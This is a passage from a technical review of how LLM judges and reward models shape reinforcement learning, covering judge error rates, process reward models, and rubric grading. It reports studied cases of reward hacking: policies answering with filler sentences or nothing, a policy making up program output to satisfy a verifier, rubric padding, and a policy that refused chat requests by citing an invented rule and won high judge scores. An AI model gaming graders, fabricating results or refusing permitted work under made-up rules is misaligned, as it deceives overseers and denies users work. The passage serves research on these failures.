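This matters for training because the policy writes the answers that the judge grades. If the policy improves while the judge stays the same, the judge may accept a growing share of the policy's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi caution that researchers haven't measured this directly during reinforcement learning. The weakest and strongest models in Zhou and colleagues' study also differ much more than a policy usually changes during a training run.

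Harder problems mainly make judges reject more correct answers. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from the same study showing that judges rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A judge that tries to solve a hard problem may get it wrong and then reject a correct response because it differs from the judge's own answer. Precision already falls on hard problems because fewer responses are correct, and rejecting some of those correct responses lowers it further.

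Using a more capable judge doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that judges which solve problems better usually also judge better, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. When the model writing the responses was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o improved the selection of responses little more than Qwen2.5-7B did. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the votes of nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. They also note that some judges approve responses with no content.

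### When nearly every response gets the same score

Partial credit helps only if the judge scores better responses higher than worse ones. In the all-failure group described earlier, the judge's scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and the best response got an advantage of +2.27. If a lenient judge instead gives all eight responses 0.9, each score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns no more than it would from an exact verifier.

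A judge can be lenient and still rank responses well. If it scores eight wrong responses between 0.7 and 0.9, it accepts all of them at a threshold of 0.5, but training can use the differences between the scores to favor the responses that came closest. Partial credit stops being useful when the scores bunch together at the top of the scale.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a version of this result for a reward that combines a judge with an exact verifier. Their policy writes only the reasoning, called a trace. A second model with fixed weights, the executor, reads the trace and writes the final answer or program, which a verifier checks. The reward for a trace is

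r = 0.5V + 0.5mu

where V is 1 if the executor's answer passes and 0 if it fails, and m is the judge's score for the trace, from 0 to 1. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without one. Multiplying m by u means that a trace earns nothing from the judge unless it changes how often the executor succeeds.

Let q be the executor's probability of success with the trace, and q₀ its probability without one. If the judge gives every trace the same score c, the expected reward is

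0.5(1 + c)q − 0.5cq₀

The second term and the factor 0.5(1 + c) are the same for every trace in the group, so neither affects the advantages. Only q differs between traces, and the verifier already measures it.

Here is an invented group of four traces for a problem that the executor solves 40% of the time without help. The advantages are calculated from expected rewards.

| Trace | Success rate | Score from a discriminating judge | Advantage | Score from a lenient judge | Advantage |
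|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and helpful | 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.33 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| Flawed but helpful | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.60 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| Sound but no help | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.97 | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| Flawed and no help | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.97 | 1.0 | −1.00 |

The discriminating judge makes the policy favour the sound trace over the flawed one when both help equally. With the lenient judge, both traces get the same advantage, as they would with the verifier alone.

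Han and colleagues saw nearly this situation in practice. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use a detailed rubric to score the traces that a policy wrote while learning to program. The judge gave full marks to 573 of the 600 logged traces. At that rate, if each trace's score were independent, all the scores would be identical in 69% of groups of eight.

The trained policy, a Qwen2.5-7B model, averaged 51.5% on four programming tests, slightly below the 52.3% it reached with the verifier alone. When Han and colleagues replaced the prompted judge with a reward model trained to tell good traces from deliberately flawed versions, the average rose to 54.9%. In a separate check on grade-school mathematics, their reward model gave good traces an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27. But those flaws were synthetic, like the altered numbers that AceMath-7B-RM detected reliably, so the gap may be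 smaller for mistakes a policy makes on its own.

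## Judges of reasoning can reward fluency over logic

A process reward model scores every step, so it could in principle penalise unsound reasoning that an answer checker misses. But when researchers train a policy on its scores alone, the policy often learns to write text that scores well without solving the problem.

### How a judge learns to score steps

A process reward model needs a label for every step in its training data. People can write these labels, but that is slow and expensive for difficult mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced people with sampling. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A second model finishes the solution N times, starting from the end of step i, and a program checks the answers. If c of the N completions are right, the step gets one of two labels:

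soft label: y_i = c/N

hard label: y_i = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

The process reward model reads the problem and the solution up to step i, then outputs a score r_i between 0 and 1. It learns by minimising

L = −Σ [y_i ln r_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − r_i)]

For a step labelled 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. Researchers still use both labels, as in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

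These labels record whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is sound. A step with a slip gets a hard label of 1 if one of eight completions corrects it, while a correct step gets a 0 if the rest of the problem is too difficult for the second model.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found that a model can be good at picking right answers without noticing bad steps. They trained the same model on labels from completions, from a prompted judge and from people, and tested how well each version found the first error in a solution. The score, which combines the rates of locating errors and of recognising error-free solutions, averaged 40.1 with completions, 46.5 with the prompted judge and 56.5 with people, although the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others.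 When the models instead had to pick the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted, the order was reversed, though the differences were small.

Their released judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, learned only from solutions where the completions and the prompted judge agreed on the location of the error. They tested it on 521 solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. It caught the error in about 56% of them, while Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, another open judge, caught about 18%. (These figures count every solution equally. The paper averages over four test sets, one of which has only seven solutions, and gets 53.9% and 26.4%.)

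### Turning step scores into one reward

A judge trained on completions estimates the chance of success given everything written so far, so its score for the last step already covers the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues recommend using that score alone. A judge trained to find errors scores each step separately, and for this kind they recommend taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores. Trainers can also add up the scores, as reinforcement learning usually does with intermediate rewards. The invented scores below show how much the rule for combining them matters.

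| Response | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 3.30 |
| Early error, confident ending | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| Sound solution and ten filler steps | as the first, then 0.8 ten times | 0.80 | 0.70 | 11.30 |
| One harmless opening sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores rewards length, because every step with a positive score adds to the total. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can never raise it, so a policy that can't solve the problem does best by writing almost nothing. If the reward is the last step's score, an error in the middle carries no separate penalty, so a policy can gain by making its ending look like the end of a successful solution. A good estimator of success would lower the last score because of the early error, and would give a low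 score to a lone opening sentence on a hard problem, so the last-score rule works only as well as the estimator.

When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a reward at the end of each reasoning step, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. With a reward model that scored only whole responses, it rose to 31.3%. They didn't compare either reward with one from an exact verifier.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small policy on the sum of its step scores and a reward for the right answer. The policy learned to raise the total by writing many short steps, some only one word or an emoji. In one example such steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but there were so many that the response earned a total of 146. Accuracy ended up lower than with the right-answer reward alone. One of their remedies subtracts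 a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never earn it. Another uses the differences between neighbouring scores, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the policy writes.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of turning a judge's scores for each reasoning step into a reward, which were adding the scores and taking the lowest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems, using a judge trained on human labels of individual steps. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the policy's average over five tests had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. The judge had given high scores to the opening steps, in which the policy discussed its approach, and low scores to the steps that carried out the solution, so the policy learned to discuss problems without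 solving them.

Using the lowest step score as the reward raised the average to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from an exact verifier, and the policy needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy. After about 270 training steps, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the policy began answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened in every run that relied on the judge alone. The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if the response ends there.

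Adding an exact check on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. That is five points higher than with the exact verifier alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, which has only 40 questions.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics and in newer models. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents trained on a judge's scores for each turn plus a reward for the result. After update 30, the judge's scores rose while the reward for results fell, because the agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing anything. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still lists using process reward models in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

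### What the judges notice

Some of this can be predicted before training by changing a solution and checking whether its score changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the seven-billion-parameter version of Skywork's judge this way. They scored each solution by its lowest step score from Qwen's judge and its last step score from Skywork's. GPT-4o made thousands of edits to solutions and their questions. Some edits changed only the wording, which should not affect the score, and others broke the logic, which should lower it. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

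| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

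Both judges correctly ignored changes of wording, but neither reliably penalized broken logic. When a step contained a false assumption, Qwen's judge usually cut the score to almost nothing, but it left the scores of many such solutions nearly unchanged. Skywork's judge lowered the score only a little on average.

Skywork's result may look worse than it is. One of the edits adds the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20 and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. If the later steps never use the assumption, the answer may still be right, so a judge that estimates the chance of a right answer need not lower its score much, even though the solution is unsound. Skywork's judge may also have given the original solutions lower scores, which would leave less room for the scores to fall.

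The paper's results are inconsistent about which judge better detects that a solution belongs to another problem. According to the text and plots, Skywork's judge usually lowers the score by about 0.8 and Qwen's mostly misses the mismatch, but the averages in the table show a slightly larger drop for Qwen's.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, February 2025) reported a related weakness in Skywork's judges and two others based on Llama. Removing the question changed their scores less than changing its numbers, swapping it for another question, or deleting parts of the solution.

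They also had the judges select the best of several solutions, to test whether the changes matter in use. A small Llama model averaged 24.8% over four tests with one attempt per problem. When a judge picked from eight attempts, the average rose to 35.2%. When the same judge didn't see the question, the average was 32.2%, which preserved about 70% of the gain. When it saw the wrong question, the average was 24.0%.

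The judges do use the question, since a wrong one ruins their choices, but they keep most of their performance without it. They can do this because solutions usually restate the numbers they use, which lets a judge check the arithmetic and the flow from step to step. But a judge can't detect that the policy misread the question without seeing it. If a judge gives little weight to a question it is given, a policy could earn a high score for a consistent solution to a different, easier problem. Xu and colleagues tested only scoring and selection, so they don't show whether a policy learns to do this.

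### Reward without accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct policies on AIME 2024 problems, with the judges' scores as the only reward. For Skywork, they switched to the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so the Skywork scores in the table above are for a different model.

With Skywork's scores as the reward, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never passed 3 to 4%, about one problem in 30.

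To measure how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Since the mathematics stayed the same, this part of the gain must have come from the wording.

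The 43% share due to wording is only an estimate. Rephrasing may slightly lower the score of any solution, whoever wrote it, and the test has no rephrased solutions from the untrained policy to measure this. If the drop were 0.02, as it was for the larger Skywork judge, the share due to wording would fall to 38%. The other 57% doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning. Rephrasing keeps the number of steps, their order and the apparent difficulty of the methods, and a policy can use all of these to raise a judge's score. The policy probably did use them, since its accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

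With Qwen's judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. Cheng and colleagues' policy had ended up behaving in much the same way, with a different judge and a larger model.

That agreement makes the collapse more convincing than two runs alone would, but the experiment was an unusually hard test for the judges. A policy of this size almost never solves an AIME problem, so in nearly every group the judge's scores alone determined which wrong answers were reinforced. An exact verifier would also have taught the policy little, and Tiwari and colleagues did not run one for comparison. On problems that Cheng and colleagues' policy could often solve, step scores helped for about 200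 training steps before the policy learned to exploit them. Requiring a final answer would have blocked the one-sentence reply, though the policy might then have found another way to avoid being wrong. Two judges are too few to show that every process reward model has these weaknesses.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The judges above output a number directly. A judge that first writes out an analysis might catch errors they miss, but it takes more compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using general chat requests, for which no exact verifier exists.

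GPT-OSS-120B was the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained on those scores to act as judges. Some learned to output a score immediately, while others learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Each small judge then provided the rewards for training several policies, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the results.

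Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly full marks from those judges, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Using larger judges delayed this drop but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving in both their own judges' scores and GPT-OSS-120B's, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The judges' accuracy before training did not predict this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request. Policies learned to exploit the larger judge with or without the rubrics. If GPT-OSS-120B was a fair measure of quality, then the less accurate judge trained the better policy.

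Liu and colleagues read over 100 responses from the most successful policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it refused the requests. Its responses cited an invented rule that forbade the task, then praised the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the trick.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 judged this policy's responses better than those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy won only 39% of comparisons. Policies based on two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so this much success may depend on the starting model.

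Imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning seems to have been essential. When the small judges learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, their policies fooled them but not GPT-OSS-120B. A judge trained to imitate another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so the same answers fool both. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict trained policies that GPT-OSS-120B rated higher than policies trained by judges that wrote 43 or 200.

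These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that judges which write out their reasoning are easier to fool with fake answers. But Huang's judges compared a short answer with a reference, a task where reasoning adds little and the policy can mislead it. A judge of open-ended chat has more to work out. Neither study tested judges that reason about each step of a mathematical solution as the sole reward in a long training run.

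### Checking the judge's criticisms

A judge can also reach the right verdict while giving the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters each for a product called Tips. An expert preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name, and matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them, and instead praised the emoji and a heading that labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters.

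A judge that chooses between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding only its choices does little to improve its reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often choose correctly but give a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the right choice by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the expert's. With this reward, the judge found 37% of the expert's reasons, up from 25% when trained on choices alone.

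They report that their judge also trained a better policy, with a gain of 7% in creative writing. But they measured that gain on Arena-Hard-V2, the benchmark on which Liu and colleagues' policy scored well by refusing to write anything.

DeepSeek applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs in late 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to read a proof, list its problems and give it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Experts had scored the training proofs. If the expert's score is s and the judge's is s′, the judge's reward is

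R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

(The judge must also use the required format.) This reward contains nothing about the listed problems, so the judge can earn full marks for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a second judge that reads the first one's analysis and checks whether the problems exist and justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of such analyses. Its own rating, R_meta, then multiplies the first judge's reward. For a proof that deserves 0.5, with invented ratings:

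| Judge's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5, names a real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0.5, invents a flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 0, exaggerates a real flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both measured that quality and rewarded the judge during training, so some of the rise could be the same kind of reward hacking, with the judge exploiting the meta-verifier.

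The policy that writes the proofs has to grade them too. Its reward, apart from the format, is

R = 0.76 · R_proof + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta

where R_proof is the judge's score for the proof, and R_score and R_meta now apply to the policy's assessment of its own work. If the policy writes a worthless proof and admits it with an accurate analysis, it earns 0.24. If it claims that the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. The formula therefore rewards a kind of honesty that Liu and colleagues' policy had learned to fake, provided that the judge has scored the proof correctly.

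Human experts provided independent evidence that the whole system works. They confirmed that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. These results used a lot of computation, with up to 64 analyses of each candidate proof. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the meta-verifier, so we can't tell from these results how much it contributed.

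The meta-verifier checks only the judge's criticisms, so it can catch an invented flaw but not a real one that the judge overlooked. Shao and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis, and label a new proof as correct only when no analysis finds a problem that survives the meta-verifier's check. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, eight independent ones have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But analyses by the same judge aren't independent, and repeating them won't reveal a kind of error that the judge can't recognise at all.

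## Which judge errors training amplifies

Two judges with the same error rate can affect training very differently. If a judge accepts wrong responses at random, the policy can't learn to trigger its mistakes more often, and the errors mostly slow learning. But if the judge always accepts one kind of wrong response, training makes that kind more common, so the judge makes the mistake more often. Such repeatable errors can halt or reverse learning, even if they are rare at first.

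### Random errors slow learning

When a pass-or-fail judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FN), and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate (FP). The gap between the two is

J = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. In the earlier comparison on MATH-500, it was 0.50 for the language-model verifier and 0.90 for the rule.

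In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how J affects GRPO. In the simplest case, with p as the share of wrong responses to a problem, they get

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy writes both right and wrong responses, so the sign of J sets the direction. When J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. When J is zero, the judge accepts right and wrong responses equally often and training has no direction. When J is negative, the policy learns to be wrong.

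They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changing the test results. The table gives accuracy on 594 held-out problems after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
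| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. Division by σ can explain this. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, a judge that makes only false negatives passes about 4% of responses, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.56. A judge that makes only false positives passes about 74%, so σ is larger and J/σ is 0.68. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to how fast the last errors disappear, but that part of their theory favours the judge that makes only false positives, which did worse here.

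For the same reason, J understates how much the language-model verifier slows learning on hard problems. With large groups, when the policy solves half of the problems, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is 1.8 times as large under the rule as under the verifier. When the policy solves a tenth of the problems, the ratio is 3.0.

The paper predicts that random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. With a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as long to reach the same accuracy. The runs were too short to test this, since the noisy ones were still behind when they stopped. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the original model. Standard GRPO includes such a penalty, and the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a lower J means lower final accuracy.

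Other experiments give mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed for 30%, although J was still 0.4.

### When a judge gives partial credit to plausible mistakes

J treats all wrong responses alike, but judges usually give more credit to a plausible mistake than to an obvious one. The replicator equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, shows what happens when several types of response compete:

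change in share = share × (score − average score)

Suppose 2% of a policy's responses to a hard problem are correct, 30% are plausible but wrong, and 68% are obvious failures. If a judge scores these 1, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, the average score is 0.268.

| Type | Share | Score | Above or below average | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 1.0 | +0.732 | +1.5 points |
| Plausible but wrong | 30% | 0.6 | +0.332 | +10.0 points |
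| Obvious failure | 68% | 0.1 | −0.168 | −11.4 points |

Plausible wrong solutions receive about 87% of the probability that moves in this first step. The share of correct solutions grows by 73%, compared with 33% for plausible wrong ones, but it starts much smaller. If the process continues in small steps, plausible wrong solutions peak at about 61% of responses, when correct ones have reached 22%. After that, the average score is above 0.6, so the share of plausible wrong solutions shrinks and correct solutions come to predominate.

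This judge ranks the three types perfectly, and its leniency only costs time. GRPO is less forgiving than the replicator equation, however. Rad and colleagues show that its update contains the share a second time, because a type of response affects the weights only as often as the policy writes it. If g is a type's change from the table, GRPO's version is

change in share = share × (g − average g)

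where the average weights each type by its share. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the direction.) In the first step, correct solutions now grow by 6% and plausible wrong ones by 15%, so the common mistake grows faster even in proportion. Continuing the calculation, correct solutions rise to about 2.4% and then fall below 1.5%, while plausible mistakes climb above 95%. Only when the obvious failures have almost gone do correct solutions start to recover, and they do so slowly.

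This model assumes the policy can adjust each type separately. But a correct solution and a plausible mistake may share most of their steps, so in a real network, reinforcing one can also make the other more likely. The model also assumes the scores stay fixed, while a developer might replace the judge or stop training early.

### Small samples can lose the correct solutions

The equations describe averages over every response the policy could write, but a training step uses only a small group. When 2% of responses are correct, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct one. In those groups, the plausible mistakes are the best responses. The update makes them more likely, and the probability they gain comes from all other responses, including correct solutions the policy didn't sample.

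If a group contains one correct response, two plausible mistakes and five obvious failures, the correct response has an advantage of +2.02, each plausible mistake +0.80 and each obvious failure −0.72. Training reinforces the correct response most, but it also reinforces the plausible mistakes. The policy depends on such groups occurring often enough to offset the others.

A larger group isn't always safer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group contains both passes and failures but misses a particular rare kind of passing response. If a share μ of responses pass and the rare kind has a share τ, the probability for a group of N is

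(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

They apply this to rare correct solutions under an exact verifier, but it holds for any grader that returns pass or fail. Suppose a judge passes both the correct solutions and the plausible mistakes in the example, so μ is 0.32 and τ is 0.02. The share of groups that produce an update without any correct response is then:

| Group size | Update without a correct response |
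|---|---|
| 2 | 41% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include a correct response. Groups of eight, a common size, are close to the worst case here.

Plyusov and colleagues also show that correct solutions missing from a group can lose probability even as the total probability of correct solutions rises. This is tolerable if the policy keeps another correct method, but if the group contains only mistakes that the judge accepts, the policy may lose every correct method. Rad and colleagues compare such losses to genetic drift, in which a small population loses a useful gene by chance. Once a policy stops writing correct solutions to a problem, even a judge that would score them accurately has none to reward.

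Something similar happens when the reward comes from a majority vote among the policy's own answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) followed a small Llama model on MATH-500 problems that it ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the final third, it received almost none, and the model rarely recovered problems it had lost. Selecting only problems that ended badly makes the decline look steeper. Still, the study reports that across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were newly solved, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

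### Errors that a policy can trigger

A policy can learn new mistakes as well as drift towards ones it already makes. If a judge rewards some feature regardless of correctness, the policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two small models, which rose from about 20% accuracy to about 90% with the unaltered verifier.

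| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapse |

The false negatives did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model answered in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but added repeated words that made the language detector fail. A verifier that rejects every answer in some subject does more harm because the policy cannot avoid the rejections.

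With the false positives, the policy could earn full marks without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the unaltered verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Accuracy fell less with "Certainly" because the policy usually still solved the problem normally after writing "Certainly!". To include "python", it wrote a program and then made up its output.

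No one could have predicted this collapse from J. These verifiers never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. Under the theory for random errors, learning could therefore slow or stop but not reverse.

Egashira and colleagues suggest two better predictors. One is how often the policy writes the feature before training. The other is the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an exact verifier would give to responses with that feature. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase that appears in both correct responses and two wrong ones therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong responses has −0.58.

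They planted many three-word phrases to test this. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to plateaus when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because training on the task made them more common along with the correct solutions. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the policy could exploit them.

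Reducing the number of errors doesn't necessarily help. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the policy did worse, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate. When the unaltered verifier was used on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step, and the policies mostly kept writing the rewarded feature alongside their correct work.

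### How policies exploit rubrics

When researchers haven't planted a judge's errors themselves, they have to find them by comparing the judge with better ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Three leading models from different companies later marked the same responses with the same rubrics.

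Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three other models rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
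| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. These rates aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because the earlier check used a majority of the three models and covered every criterion. Part of the rise could also come from the policy running out of real improvements, so that mistakes make up a larger share of its new credits. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the other models' scores had levelled off, so the policy was gaining credit that the other models didn't give it.

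Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with GPT-OSS-120B the score was still rising at the end of training.

The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. The mix also barely changed during training, so training seems to have made the same kinds of errors more frequent without adding new ones.

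A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. When the three models used the medical rubrics, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

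About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, while under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The models that compared the responses may also share some biases, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

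### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases to a rubric judge to see when a policy would learn to exploit them. The reward was the judge's ordinary score, plus 0.5 if the response had a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four such features, one per run. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

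The start of hacking depended on whether the feature tended to accompany successful responses. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. The ratio is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began | Auditing agent's estimate |
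|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |
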